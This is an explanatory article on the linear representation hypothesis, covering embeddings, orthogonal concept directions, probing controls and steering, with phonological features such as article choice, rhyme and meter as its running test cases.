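# Concepts as orthogonal directions in neural networks, with rhyme and meter as test cases

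## Word vectors, directions, rhyme and meter

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in the spaces of numbers they compute with. When a network processes the word "queen", it represents the word as a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. According to the hypothesis, a property such as "female" corresponds to a straight line along which such points can move. A common related claim is that unrelated concepts lie at right angles, so changing one does not affect the other. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the term's popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, and counts 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from two in 2022.

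Most of the standard examples concern meaning. Sound is a harder test, because a language model trained only on text receives no audio. Does such a model still have a direction for how words sound?

The simplest case is the English indefinite article, which is "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound, whatever the spelling ("an hour", "a university"). In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied the vectors that small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models store for their vocabularies. For each model, they trained a linear classifier, which finds one direction that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. They trained it on about 9,000 to 10,000 words whose spelling and sound agree, like "apple" and "banana", then tested it on exceptions, where a rule based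 on the first letter is always wrong. It classified 41 of 41 exceptions correctly for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma. The labels came from the articles used before each word in Wikipedia, so strictly speaking the direction tracks which article a word takes, and tracks sound only through that.

### From text to probabilities

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the" as the next word after "So long and thanks for".

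A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (whole words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, "thanks for all the" becomes 5, 4000, 10532, 2224. These numbers are only labels, so it doesn't matter that 4000 is larger than 5.

Each number picks out a row of the embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This row is the token's embedding. Multiplying a "one-hot" vector, which is all zeros except for a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary, by the matrix gives the same row. Training sets the values in the rows, and after training a token has the same embedding wherever it appears.

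The network then adds information about position and passes the vectors through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, which add context. In each block, a mechanism called attention takes a weighted sum of information from earlier tokens, a small feedforward network processes the result, and the block adds both outputs to the running vector at that position. This running vector is called the hidden state at that position and layer. "Bank" has one token embedding, but its hidden state after a sentence about a pond differs from its hidden state after a sentence about a loan.

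At the top, the network compares the last hidden state *h* with an unembedding vector *u* for every token in the vocabulary. The comparison is an inner product (defined below), and it gives each token a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(y) = exp(*h* · *u*ᵧ) / Σ exp(*h* · *u*), summing over all tokens.

Real networks also rescale *h* just before this step. Many use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a token's embedding and unembedding vectors are identical. This is called weight tying, and all three models in Kim and Lee's main experiments use it.

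### Vectors, angles and directions

A vector is a list of numbers. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues described words by their ratings for pleasantness, emotional intensity and control, which made "heartbreak" (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). Jurafsky and Martin credit them with first expressing the idea that a word's meaning can be a point in space. Each of these coordinates had a meaning because people had chosen it. A learned embedding gets its coordinates from training instead, and a concept may lie along a direction that combines many of them.

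The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. In two dimensions, *v* · *w* = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂. The length of a vector is the square root of its inner product with itself. Longer vectors give larger inner products, as Singh (2024) points out in *Natural Language Processing*, so to compare directions one usually divides the inner product by both lengths. This gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Vectors whose inner product is zero are orthogonal.

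Let *s* = (0.6, 0.8) be the direction for "starts with a vowel sound" and *t* = (0.8, −0.6) the direction for "has to do with time". Both have length 1, and they are orthogonal because their inner product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The inner product of a word's vector with a direction of length 1 is the word's component along that direction. Multiplying the direction by this component gives the word's projection onto it.

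| Word | Coordinates | Component along *s* (vowel sound) | Component along *t* (time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hour | (11, −2) | 5 | 10 |
| apple | (−5, 10) | 5 | −10 |
| week | (5, −10) | −5 | 10 |
| banana | (−11, 2) | −5 | −10 |

For "hour", the component along *s* is 11 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 5. Neither coordinate alone sorts the words by sound, but the component along *s* does. The first coordinates, for example, are 11 and −5 for the vowel words and 5 and −11 for the consonant words, so no cutoff separates the two pairs. A direction therefore need not be a coordinate, or a neuron, a single unit of the network whose activity supplies one coordinate.

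In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) trained a probe on word embeddings from a small Llama model. A probe is a small model that reads a property off a network's vectors, and this one predicts which of 44 English speech sounds a word contains from its 2,048-number embedding. It predicted the right sounds for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% for the same kind of probe on random embeddings. The probe has 2,048 weights for each speech sound, so a sound's direction can draw on every coordinate of the embedding.

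The individual coordinates matter little, because rotating the space changes them but preserves the angles between vectors. If we rotate the plane so that *t* lies along the first axis and *s* along the second, "hour" moves from (11, −2) to (10, 5) and "week" from (5, −10) to (10, −5), and only the second coordinate now represents sound. The inner product of "hour" and "week" is 55 + 20 = 75 before the rotation and 100 − 25 = 75 after it. Both words keep their length of √125, so their cosine is 0.6 both times. The network's output scores are also inner products, so rotating the final hidden state and all the unembedding vectors together would not change any probability. Stretching the space along one axis, however, does change angles in general, which makes it harder to measure whether two concepts are orthogonal.

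The example also shows that two words can share a property and still have a negative cosine. "Hour" and "apple" have the same component along *s*, but their cosine is −0.6 because the difference in the other property outweighs what they share. A cosine between whole word vectors reflects everything the vectors encode. *What's the plan?* (2026), a study of how models prepare a rhyme in advance, therefore compared the average cosine of token embeddings within families of rhyming words with the average across families. In Gemma 2 9B, the averages were relatively high both within and across families.

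A researcher can also use a direction to change a vector. Subtract from "hour" its projection on *s*, which is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The result, (8, −6), has no sound component left, and its time component is still 10. Add −5 units of *s* and the point lands on (5, −10), which is "week". Kim and Lee did the same with realistic embeddings. From an embedding *z* and their article direction *d* they computed

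*z* − (*z* · *d*)*d* + α*d*,

with α as the amount of "vowel-ness" they wanted. They drew 500 artificial embeddings at random from a distribution fitted to the real ones, gave them to a placeholder token, and had each model translate a Chinese sentence containing that token into English. As α rose from the average for consonant words to the average for vowel words, the models' preference moved from "a" to "an". No model could have memorized an article for a word that did not exist, so the direction plays a part in the choice.

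Orthogonality matters because it determines what else changes when someone steers a model along a direction. Shifting the final hidden state by α*d* changes the score of a token with unembedding vector *u* by α(*d* · *u*). Tokens whose vectors are orthogonal to *d* keep their scores, and their probabilities keep the same ratios to one another. If the direction for sound overlapped with the direction for time, steering a model towards certain vowel sounds would also steer it towards words about time, such as "clock" and "calendar".

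### Phonemes, stress, rhyme and meter

A phoneme is a distinct speech sound, such as the vowel in "keen". Aalto University's *linguistic structure of speech* explains that phonemes are abstract units, so two speakers may pronounce a word differently and still produce the same phonemes. English letters do not correspond one-to-one with phonemes. In examples from Jurafsky and Martin, the letter c stands for one sound in "cougar" and another in "cell", and the k sound of "cougar" is also part of the x in "fox".

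A syllable is a vowel or vowel-like sound together with the consonants that belong to it. "Dog" has one syllable and "catnip" has two. Stress is the extra prominence of one syllable over its neighbors. It can distinguish words with the same spelling, such as the noun "content", which is stressed on the first syllable, and the adjective "content", which is stressed on the second. The CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, a standard resource with about 134,000 word forms, records phonemes and stress. Its entry for "table" is T EY1 B AH0 L, where 1 marks the stressed vowel and 0 marks the unstressed one.

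Two words form a perfect rhyme when they share the stressed vowel and every sound after it, regardless of spelling. Liao and Shi (2026) use this definition in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, with the example of "night" and "kite", which rhyme but have little spelling in common. "Cough" and "tough" share their last four letters but do not rhyme. The matching part, from the last stressed vowel onward, is the rhyme ending, which can be longer than a syllable, as in "nation" and "station".

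Meter is the regular pattern of stressed and unstressed syllables in a line of verse. A line of iambic pentameter has five pairs of syllables, each unstressed then stressed. The usual example is Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", which divides into "shall I, com-PARE, thee TO, a SUM-, mer's DAY". People wouldn't normally stress "to" in conversation, but its position in the line gives it a beat here.

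Rhyme and meter place different demands on a model. A word's rhyme ending is mostly fixed, so a token embedding could in principle contain it, but a word's stress in a line of verse depends on the surrounding words. Even outside verse, the noun "content" and the adjective "content" are stressed differently, yet they can share one token and therefore one embedding, in which case only the hidden state can differ between them.

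Tokenization makes rhyme and meter harder to learn. The written words "night" and "kite" share an i and a t, but if each is a single token, the network receives only two row numbers. These are equivalent to two one-hot vectors, and the inner product of any two different one-hot vectors is zero, so at the input "night" is exactly as far from "kite" as it is from "banana". The network has to learn which words sound alike during training, from traces that pronunciation leaves in writing, such as the choice between "a" and "an" before a noun, the words that poets place at the ends of paired lines, and pages that describe how to say things. A tokenizer may also split longer words into pieces that aren't syllables, such as "mus" and "ical" for "musical", which is pronounced mu-si-cal. Liao and Shi found that mismatches of this kind tend to go with weaker information about sound in the hidden states.

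### Three questions

The article experiments are good evidence that one narrow property with two values has a direction, but rhyme and meter may not have directions at all. A rhyme ending has many possible values, and a beat in a line of verse depends on everything before it.

If the directions exist, it is still hard to establish whether those for unrelated concepts are orthogonal. Lee and colleagues stress that even random vectors are nearly orthogonal in spaces with very many dimensions, so a cosine close to zero proves little until it is compared with what chance would produce.

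*Phun-Bench* (2026) tested language models on the sounds of Chinese and found them excellent at recalling how to pronounce characters but generally weak on tasks that require an understanding of sound, such as judging whether two words rhyme. One possible explanation is that the models have no axis for the concepts they get wrong. Kim and Lee's results suggest that a model may also have a direction for a concept but fail to use it reliably when asked about the concept outright. When the researchers moved invented words along the article direction, the models' choice between "a" and "an" changed accordingly. The same movement had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the models' answers when they were asked whether the invented word began with a vowel sound.

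## What it means for a concept to be a direction

In the 1950s, psychologists who described words by their ratings already treated properties as directions. Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957), in *The Measurement of Meaning*, asked 100 students to rate 20 concepts, among them "lady", "sin" and "tornado", on 50 seven-step scales such as "rough" to "smooth". They treated each scale as a straight line through the origin of a space, then looked for a small set of orthogonal axes that would account for the ratings. Three axes, which they named evaluation, potency and activity, accounted for almost half of the variation.

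The axes were at right angles because Osgood and colleagues kept them that way during the fitting. But the individual scales overlapped. Students tended to rate good things as strong and active too, and the researchers had trouble finding scales that were independent of evaluation.

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors also built spaces out of "quality dimensions" such as color, size and shape, but in his theory a concept is a region of the space rather than an axis. *Criteria of naturalness in conceptual spaces* quotes his 1990 proposal that a property is natural only if its region is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. The standard example is color, with the dimensions hue, saturation and brightness. Orange occupies a region between red and yellow. Moving from red through orange eventually leads to yellow, so no direction leads to more and more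 orange. In Hernández Conde's account of the theory in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, nouns combine regions from several domains, so "apple" would need regions for color, shape and taste.

A concept with two values can be both a direction and a convex region, because a linear classifier with a cutoff divides the space into two halves, and each half is convex. But a concept can have a convex region without having a direction of its own. This matters for concepts with many values, such as rhyme endings.

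Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, objected to treating similarity as distance in the first place. The distance from *a* to *b* has to equal the distance from *b* to *a*, but 66 of 69 students preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two more groups of 77 students rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, and the average was higher when the less prominent country came first. Distances also obey the triangle inequality: the direct route from *a* to *c* can't be longer than the route through *b*. Yet Jamaica is similar to Cuba, and Cuba (in 1977) to Russia, while Jamaica and Russia seem to have nothing in common. Tversky proposed comparing sets of features instead. If *A* and *B* are the features of *a* and *b*, and *f* measures how prominent a set of features is, then

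similarity of *a* to *b* = θ*f*(shared features) − α*f*(features only in *A*) − β*f*(features only in *B*).

When α is larger than β, the comparison is lopsided in the way the students' ratings were.

This is a good argument against measuring human similarity by the distance or cosine between two fixed points, since neither depends on the order of the points. It is a weaker argument against the idea that concepts are directions, which says only that one property varies along one line. Jamaica and Cuba can be close along a direction for geography while Cuba and Russia are close along another for politics. Tversky also accepted that symmetry is a useful approximation in many contexts.

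### Three senses of "linear"

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three things researchers mean when they say a language model represents a concept linearly.

- **Subspace:** The difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" is parallel to the difference between "queen" and "king", and to the difference for every other pair of this kind.
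- **Measurement:** A linear probe can read the concept from a hidden state, for example how likely the next word is to be French.
- **Intervention:** Adding a suitable vector to a hidden state changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone, so that the output switches from English to French but keeps its meaning.

To relate the three, they define a concept as anything that can change in isolation. They specify each concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of output words that differ only in that concept. The pairs for male→female include man/woman and king/queen. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Male→female and English→French are separable because English has "king" and "queen" and French has "roi" and "reine". English→French and English→Russian are not, because a word can't be switched to French and to Russian at once.

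The rest follows from the softmax formula, which makes the probability of a word *y* proportional to exp(*h* · *u*(*y*)), where *h* is the final hidden state and *u*(*y*) the word's unembedding vector. The total that the formula divides by is the same for every word, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = *h* · (*u*(queen) − *u*(king)).

So only the difference between the two unembedding vectors matters. Park and colleagues say that a direction *g* represents a concept if, for every counterfactual pair (Y₀, Y₁),

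*u*(Y₁) − *u*(Y₀) = α*g*, with α > 0.

The number α may vary from pair to pair, so the differences have to point the same way but needn't be equally long.

Their first theorem connects this to measurement. Suppose we know that the next word is one of the pair. Then

logit P(Y₁ | Y₀ or Y₁) = α(*h* · *g*),

where logit *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. In words, the log-odds of the female word are proportional to the inner product of the hidden state with *g*, and the same *g* works for every pair. The proof just puts the definition of *g* into the formula for two words.

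The second theorem is about intervention and uses a second vector, *v*, which comes from contexts instead of output words. "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," lead to different probabilities for male and female words, but ideally to the same probabilities for everything separable from gender. If the hidden states of all such pairs of contexts differ along one direction, that direction is *v*. Park and colleagues show that *v* · *g* is then positive, and that *v* · *f* = 0 for the direction *f* of any separable concept, such as English→French. Replacing *h* with *h* + *cv* changes the log-odds for gender to α(*h* · *g*) + α*c*(*v* · *g*), which rise with *c*. The log-odds for language become α(*h* · *f*) + α*c*(*v* · *f*), and they don't change because the last term is zero.

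### King, queen, roi and reine

A made-up example in two dimensions shows why *g* and *v* can differ. Let the gender direction be *g* = (2, 0) and the French direction be *f* = (1, 2). They aren't orthogonal, because *g* · *f* = 2. The vector *v* = (2, −1) meets the conditions of the theorem, because *v* · *g* = 4 and *v* · *f* = 0. For a context that favors "king", let *h* = (−0.5, −1).

| Word | Unembedding vector | Score *h* · *u* | Score after adding ½*v* to *h* | Score after adding ½*g* to *h* |
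|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 1) | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| queen | (2, 1) | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| roi | (1, 3) | −3.5 | −4 | −2.5 |
| reine | (3, 3) | −4.5 | −3 | −1.5 |

At first "queen" scores 1 less than "king", and "reine" scores 1 less than "roi". Both gaps equal *h* · *g*, as the first theorem requires. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the probability of "queen" is 27%.

Adding ½*v* raises this to 73%, and does the same for "reine" against "roi". The gap between "roi" and "king" is still −2.5, so the probability of "roi" against "king" stays at 8%. Adding ½*g* has the same effect on gender, but it also raises the probability of "roi" against "king" from 8% to 18%. This side effect would disappear if *g* and *f* were orthogonal. Park and colleagues propose a different inner product, the causal inner product, under which separable concepts are orthogonal and *g* and *v* coincide.

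Both theorems assume that a shared direction exists, and experiments are needed to find out whether one does. They also apply only to the last hidden state, because the softmax formula applies only there. Lee and colleagues point out that in experiments, directions are usually clearest and steering most effective in the middle of the network. In one study they cite, which looked at properties such as truthfulness and flattery, probing and steering both worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. There is no settled explanation for why the middle layers work best.

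### Word analogies

The four vectors in the table form a parallelogram, as they must if gender and language both have exact directions. "Queen" minus "king" is then parallel to "reine" minus "roi", and the other two sides are also parallel. As early as 1973, the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson used the same shape to model analogy problems such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" The method for solving "*A* is to *B* as *C* is to what?" is to compute *B* − *A* + *C* and take the nearest word. In a well-known example, "king" − "man" + "woman" lands near "queen".

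Analogies were the first large test of whether learned word vectors have shared directions. GloVe, a 2014 set of word vectors based on counts of which words occur near each other, reportedly got 75% of an early set of analogies right. Lee and colleagues recount that its accuracy was below 30% on BATS, a larger set from 2016 that covers more kinds of relation. The vectors evidently captured some relations much better than others.

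Even the 75% may overstate the model's success. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier findings that *B* − *A* + *C* often lies closest to one of the three words in the question, and that the expected answer ranks first only because the test excludes those words. If the step from "man" to "woman" is short, the sum stays close to "king", and "queen" may rank first because it is one of the nearest words to "king". A model could then pass the test without having any direction for gender.

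The test can also be too strict. Park and colleagues' definition lets α vary, so the step from "man" to "woman" could be twice as long as the step from "king" to "queen". The two steps would still share a direction, but adding the longer one to "king" would overshoot "queen" and might land nearer to another word.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the parallelogram describes the analogies people and language models make. They gave six models 846 problems that people had answered in an earlier study, and recruited 390 people to rate a large sample of the answers on a seven-point scale. The models' answers scored slightly higher on average than the human answers, by 0.18 points for the best model, GPT-5-mini. The advantage was largest where the models' answers fitted a parallelogram in GloVe's space better than the human answers did. Given "diary is to person as crown is to what?", models produced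 "monarch", which raters preferred to the best human answer, "king". When the researchers compared only the most common human and model answers, the models' advantage disappeared, but answers that fitted a parallelogram better still tended to get higher ratings.

The parallelogram was less good at predicting the full range of people's answers. A simpler rule, which ignores *A* and *B* and ranks words by their similarity to *C*, placed 84% of human answers in the top 0.1% of the vocabulary, against 78% for the parallelogram. Liu and colleagues then adjusted the GloVe vectors to make analogies fit parallelograms better, using word pairs that didn't appear in the test. This raised the share of the parallelogram's first guesses that matched a human answer from 4.8% to 9.8%.

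For four open language models, the researchers tested whether answers that formed better parallelograms in the model's own hidden states also got better ratings. The relationship was much weaker than in GloVe. The standardized effect was between 0.03 and 0.09 for words presented alone, compared with 0.19 for GloVe, and it was weaker still for words inside the full analogy. So a model can give answers that form a parallelogram in another model's vectors without having a clear one in its own. Many of these problems involve loose relations, such as "beggar" to "poverty", so the result doesn't rule out consistent directions for simpler concepts like gender or plural.

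### Directions in Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested 27 simpler concepts directly, in the unembedding vectors of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Most of the concepts came from BATS, including singular→plural, country→capital and male→female. For each pair of words, they averaged the differences of all the other pairs for that concept and measured how closely the pair's own difference matched the direction of that average. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the differences aligned much better than those of 100,000 random pairs. The exception was thing→part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

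This looks far better than GloVe's score on BATS, but this test is easier. A pair only has to line up better than random pairs, whereas an analogy test requires finding one word in the whole vocabulary. Some samples were also small, because both words had to be single tokens ("princess" splits into "prin" and "cess"). Male→female had 11 pairs and pronoun→possessive had only four.

The other two senses also held up. The French→Spanish direction, which came from 35 pairs of translated words, separated hidden states for French Wikipedia text from those for Spanish text, although the researchers never trained it to do so. The male→female direction did not separate them. For the intervention, the researchers took contexts such as "Long live the", where the most likely next word was "king", and added increasing amounts of the male→female steering vector. "Queen" soon became the most likely word.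 At three-quarters of the largest amount, "king" had dropped out of the top five, and "lady", "woman" and "women" had entered it. The steering did not make the capitalized "King" more likely relative to "king", which is what the second theorem predicts for a separable concept. The vector makes all female words more likely, including those that don't suit the sentence, such as "women" after "Long live the".

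One direction isn't always enough. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, allow a concept to occupy a subspace of one or more dimensions and set four conditions for it:

- Removing the subspace removes all information about the concept.
- The subspace alone preserves all of that information.
- Removing it does no harm to other information.
- It contains nothing besides the concept.

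The first condition is hard to meet when concepts are correlated. If a model only used "walk" in the plural and "goes" in the singular, the choice of verb would still reveal the number after someone removed the direction for number. Guerner and colleagues therefore pair the concept part of one hidden state with the remainder of another, which breaks the correlation. In two language models, they used a single dimension to control whether an English verb was singular or plural. The same method failed for grammatical gender in French.

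### Strong and weak forms

In the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, all the features a network uses are directions, while in the weak form only some need to be. Lee and colleagues take this distinction from a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and researchers have found several, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. No experiment could refute the weak form, because if thing→part turns out to have no direction, a defender can say that it wasn't one of the "some".

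Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the hypothesis true?" isn't a well-defined question. A claim becomes testable once it fixes four things: the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. Let *z*(*x*) be the vector at that place for an input *x*, and *y*(*x*) the correct value of the feature. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix *W* and some vector *b* give

average loss of (*Wz*(*x*) + *b*) against *y*(*x*) ≤ ε,

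with the average taken over the dataset. The loss could be the share of wrong answers, and ε is the error one is prepared to tolerate. This covers only whether the information is there in linear form. Whether the model uses it is a separate claim, which requires an intervention that changes the output in the expected way.

Whether a linear probe finds a direction for a concept can depend on how the concept is defined. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello, then used linear probes to read the board from its hidden states. The probes were right 62% to 75% of the time when they had to tell black pieces from white ones, but 99% of the time on the same boards and model when they had to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The model represented pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of by color. "Gender" can also mean different things, such as the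 step from "king" to "queen", the grammatical gender of a French noun, or the assumption that a nurse is a woman, and finding a direction for one of these is not evidence of a direction for another.

By this standard, the claim from the experiments on "a" and "an" is fairly complete, since the experiments fix all four things and include an intervention. The claim that "the model has a direction for rhyme" is much less complete because it leaves the feature unspecified. The feature might be whether a word rhymes with "night", which has two values, or the word's rhyme ending, which has many. It might also be whether two given words rhyme, which is a property of the pair. A model could have a direction for one of these features and not for the others.

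Counterfactual pairs are also hard to find for sound. "King" and "queen" differ in little besides gender, but two words with different rhyme endings nearly always differ in meaning too. "A" and "an" are a rare exception. Lee and colleagues note a similar difficulty with features that have no natural opposite, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for which researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet. Most of the evidence on rhyme and meter therefore has to come from probes trained on many labeled words, where differences in meaning can average out.

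## What probes show, and what they leave open

When there are no counterfactual pairs to subtract, the usual way to find a concept's direction is to train a linear probe. For a property with two values, researchers run many labeled words through a network, record a vector *z* for each, and look for weights *w* and a number *b* that make

P(property | *z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *z* + *b*)))

close to 1 for words that have the property and close to 0 for the others. This is logistic regression. A training procedure adjusts *w* and *b* in small steps to reduce the average error, while the network itself stays fixed. In the made-up example with "hour" and "week", *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = 0 give "hour" a 99.3% probability of starting with a vowel sound and "week" a probability of 0.7%. The probe's direction is *w* divided by its length. For a property with many values, the probe has one weight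 vector per value, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Researchers then test the probe on examples they kept out of training. A high score is often taken to mean more than it does, so it helps to separate four claims:

- The property can be decoded, meaning that a probe can read it from the vectors.
- The property lies on one direction, so that nothing outside that direction reveals it.
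- The model uses the direction to produce its output.
- The model can report the property when someone asks about it.

A probe's good test score supports the claim that a concept can be decoded from a network's activations, but not that the network uses the concept. Lee and colleagues complain that work on the linear representation hypothesis often fails to distinguish these two claims.

### Random labels and random vectors

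A probe with enough weights can learn a property that the network doesn't represent by memorizing which words have it. To measure how serious this problem is, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech (45 tags for nouns, verbs and so on) from ELMo, a 2018 language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might count as a verb wherever it appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent the random tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognizing individual words.

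| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real tags. But the probe with a hidden layer, which can combine coordinates non-linearly, does almost as well on nonsense tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

Memorization helps a probe only when the same words appear in training and in the test. If researchers keep the test words out of training, no probe can do better than chance on random tags. Probes for sound usually work on word lists, which are easy to split this way.

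Some researchers have criticized the use of random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned weights would solve the random task for every word it had seen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that scores on random tags dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained network with a random one, so these scores depend on the vectors as well as on the probe. The difference between scores on real and random tags is therefore only a rough guide to how much a probe memorizes.

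Another control keeps the labels but replaces the trained vectors with random ones. Every word still has its own vector, but similar words no longer have similar vectors. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, used this control when they probed token embeddings for letters, and Liao and Shi used it for sounds. If a probe does better with the trained vectors, they must have acquired something useful in training.

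For hidden states, an untrained network with random weights is a stricter comparison, because it also preserves the architecture and the way the network mixes information from neighboring words. It can undo a result completely. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes probes on a network that designs molecules. The probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy, and for every other property the untrained copy also came within 0.036. Training had clearly taught the network something, since only the trained version could design good molecules, but the probes weren't sensitive to it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar false alarm in language. A probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews to some extent from a language model with random weights. (The title refers to a 2009 brain scan in which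 standard statistics found emotional responses in a dead fish.)

Hewitt and Liang's experiment has the same problem on a smaller scale. Even with an untrained network on top of ELMo's basic word vectors, a linear probe got 96.3% of the parts of speech right. Most words have a usual part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can usually label it correctly.

### Removing a direction and training again

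Neither control can establish that a property lies on one direction. For that, researchers remove the direction and see whether a new probe can still find the property. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into a procedure called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe.
2. Subtract from every vector its projection onto the probe's direction.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
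4. Repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing.

"Null It Out" (Ravfogel et al., 2020) describes a method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes the direction it uses from the vectors. The paper tests this on gender in GloVe word vectors, using 7,500 male-leaning words, 7,500 female-leaning words and 7,500 neutral ones. At first, a linear probe distinguished male from female words perfectly. After 35 rounds, a linear probe's accuracy was down to 49.3%, but a probe with a hidden layer still reached 85%. Information about gender was therefore spread over dozens of directions, and some of it was not linear.

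This is consistent with the finding that pairs such as "king" and "queen" differ along a shared direction. Words that merely lean male or female also share other features, such as the topics they appear with, and a new probe can detect those instead. Guerner and colleagues' warning about correlated concepts applies here too.

Retraining the probe also matters when testing whether a model uses a property. A common experiment deletes the probe's direction and measures how much worse the model gets. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses two coordinates to explain why the result can mislead. Suppose a network stores a yes/no property *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new one can read *y* from the second coordinate without any loss. Whether the model gets worse depends on which copy its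 later layers read, but the network still stores the property in either case.

Jiang deleted the direction a probe had found in a small network trained to track how deeply brackets are nested. Accuracy fell by nearly a third, yet a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. In a pretrained model tracking whether a string so far contained an odd or even number of ones, deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. This small drop doesn't show that the model can do without the property, because when Jiang kept removing directions until no linear probe beat chance, the model lost almost all its accuracy. Across two pretrained models, this fuller removal eliminated 71% and 89% of the accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated less than 3%.

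A probe's accuracy in reading a property is also a poor guide to how much the model relies on that property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the language model BERT and found that the damage to its word predictions did not correlate with the probes' accuracy.

### Steering

Steering tests more directly whether a model uses a direction. If moving a vector along the direction changes the output as expected for the concept, the direction is at least connected to the model's behavior, though the model may also represent the concept elsewhere. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes a direction that reliably switched the language of a model's output. Removing that direction often had a strong effect too, but did not completely erase the information about language.

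A failed steering experiment is harder to interpret, because the best direction for reading a concept is usually not the best one for changing it. Suppose the average vectors of true and false statements differ by (2, 2), and within each group the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4. A probe should rely less on the second coordinate because it is noisier. Dividing each coordinate's difference by its variance gives the ideal weights, (2, 0.5). Along this direction, the group averages are 2.2 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.8 along (2, 2). But to turn a typical false statement into a typical true one, we have to add (2, 2), which is 31 degrees from the probe's direction.

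Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They adjusted the steering strength for each direction so that all disturbed the models' predictions on neutral sentences equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between the averages than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. A weak effect from steering along a probe's weights is therefore not good evidence that the model makes no use of the concept.

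A probe's direction can also include information the model doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) broke down the direction of a truth probe in a Gemma 2 model, using a second network that splits hidden states into many separate features. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Deleting the same number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%.

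### Black and white, or mine and yours

All these controls assume that the researchers have chosen the right property. The Othello experiments from the previous section show what can happen when they haven't. The eight-layer model was trained only on lists of legal moves, with no description of the board or the rules. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the original study, found that probes with a hidden layer could reconstruct the board from the hidden states but that linear probes did poorly. This suggested that the model stored the board non-linearly.

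In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but changed the labels to "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move.

| Method | Accuracy, lowest to highest layer score |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 34–37% |
| Guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game | 62% |
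| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 62–75% |
| Probe with a hidden layer for black, white or empty | 63–99% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 91–99.6% |

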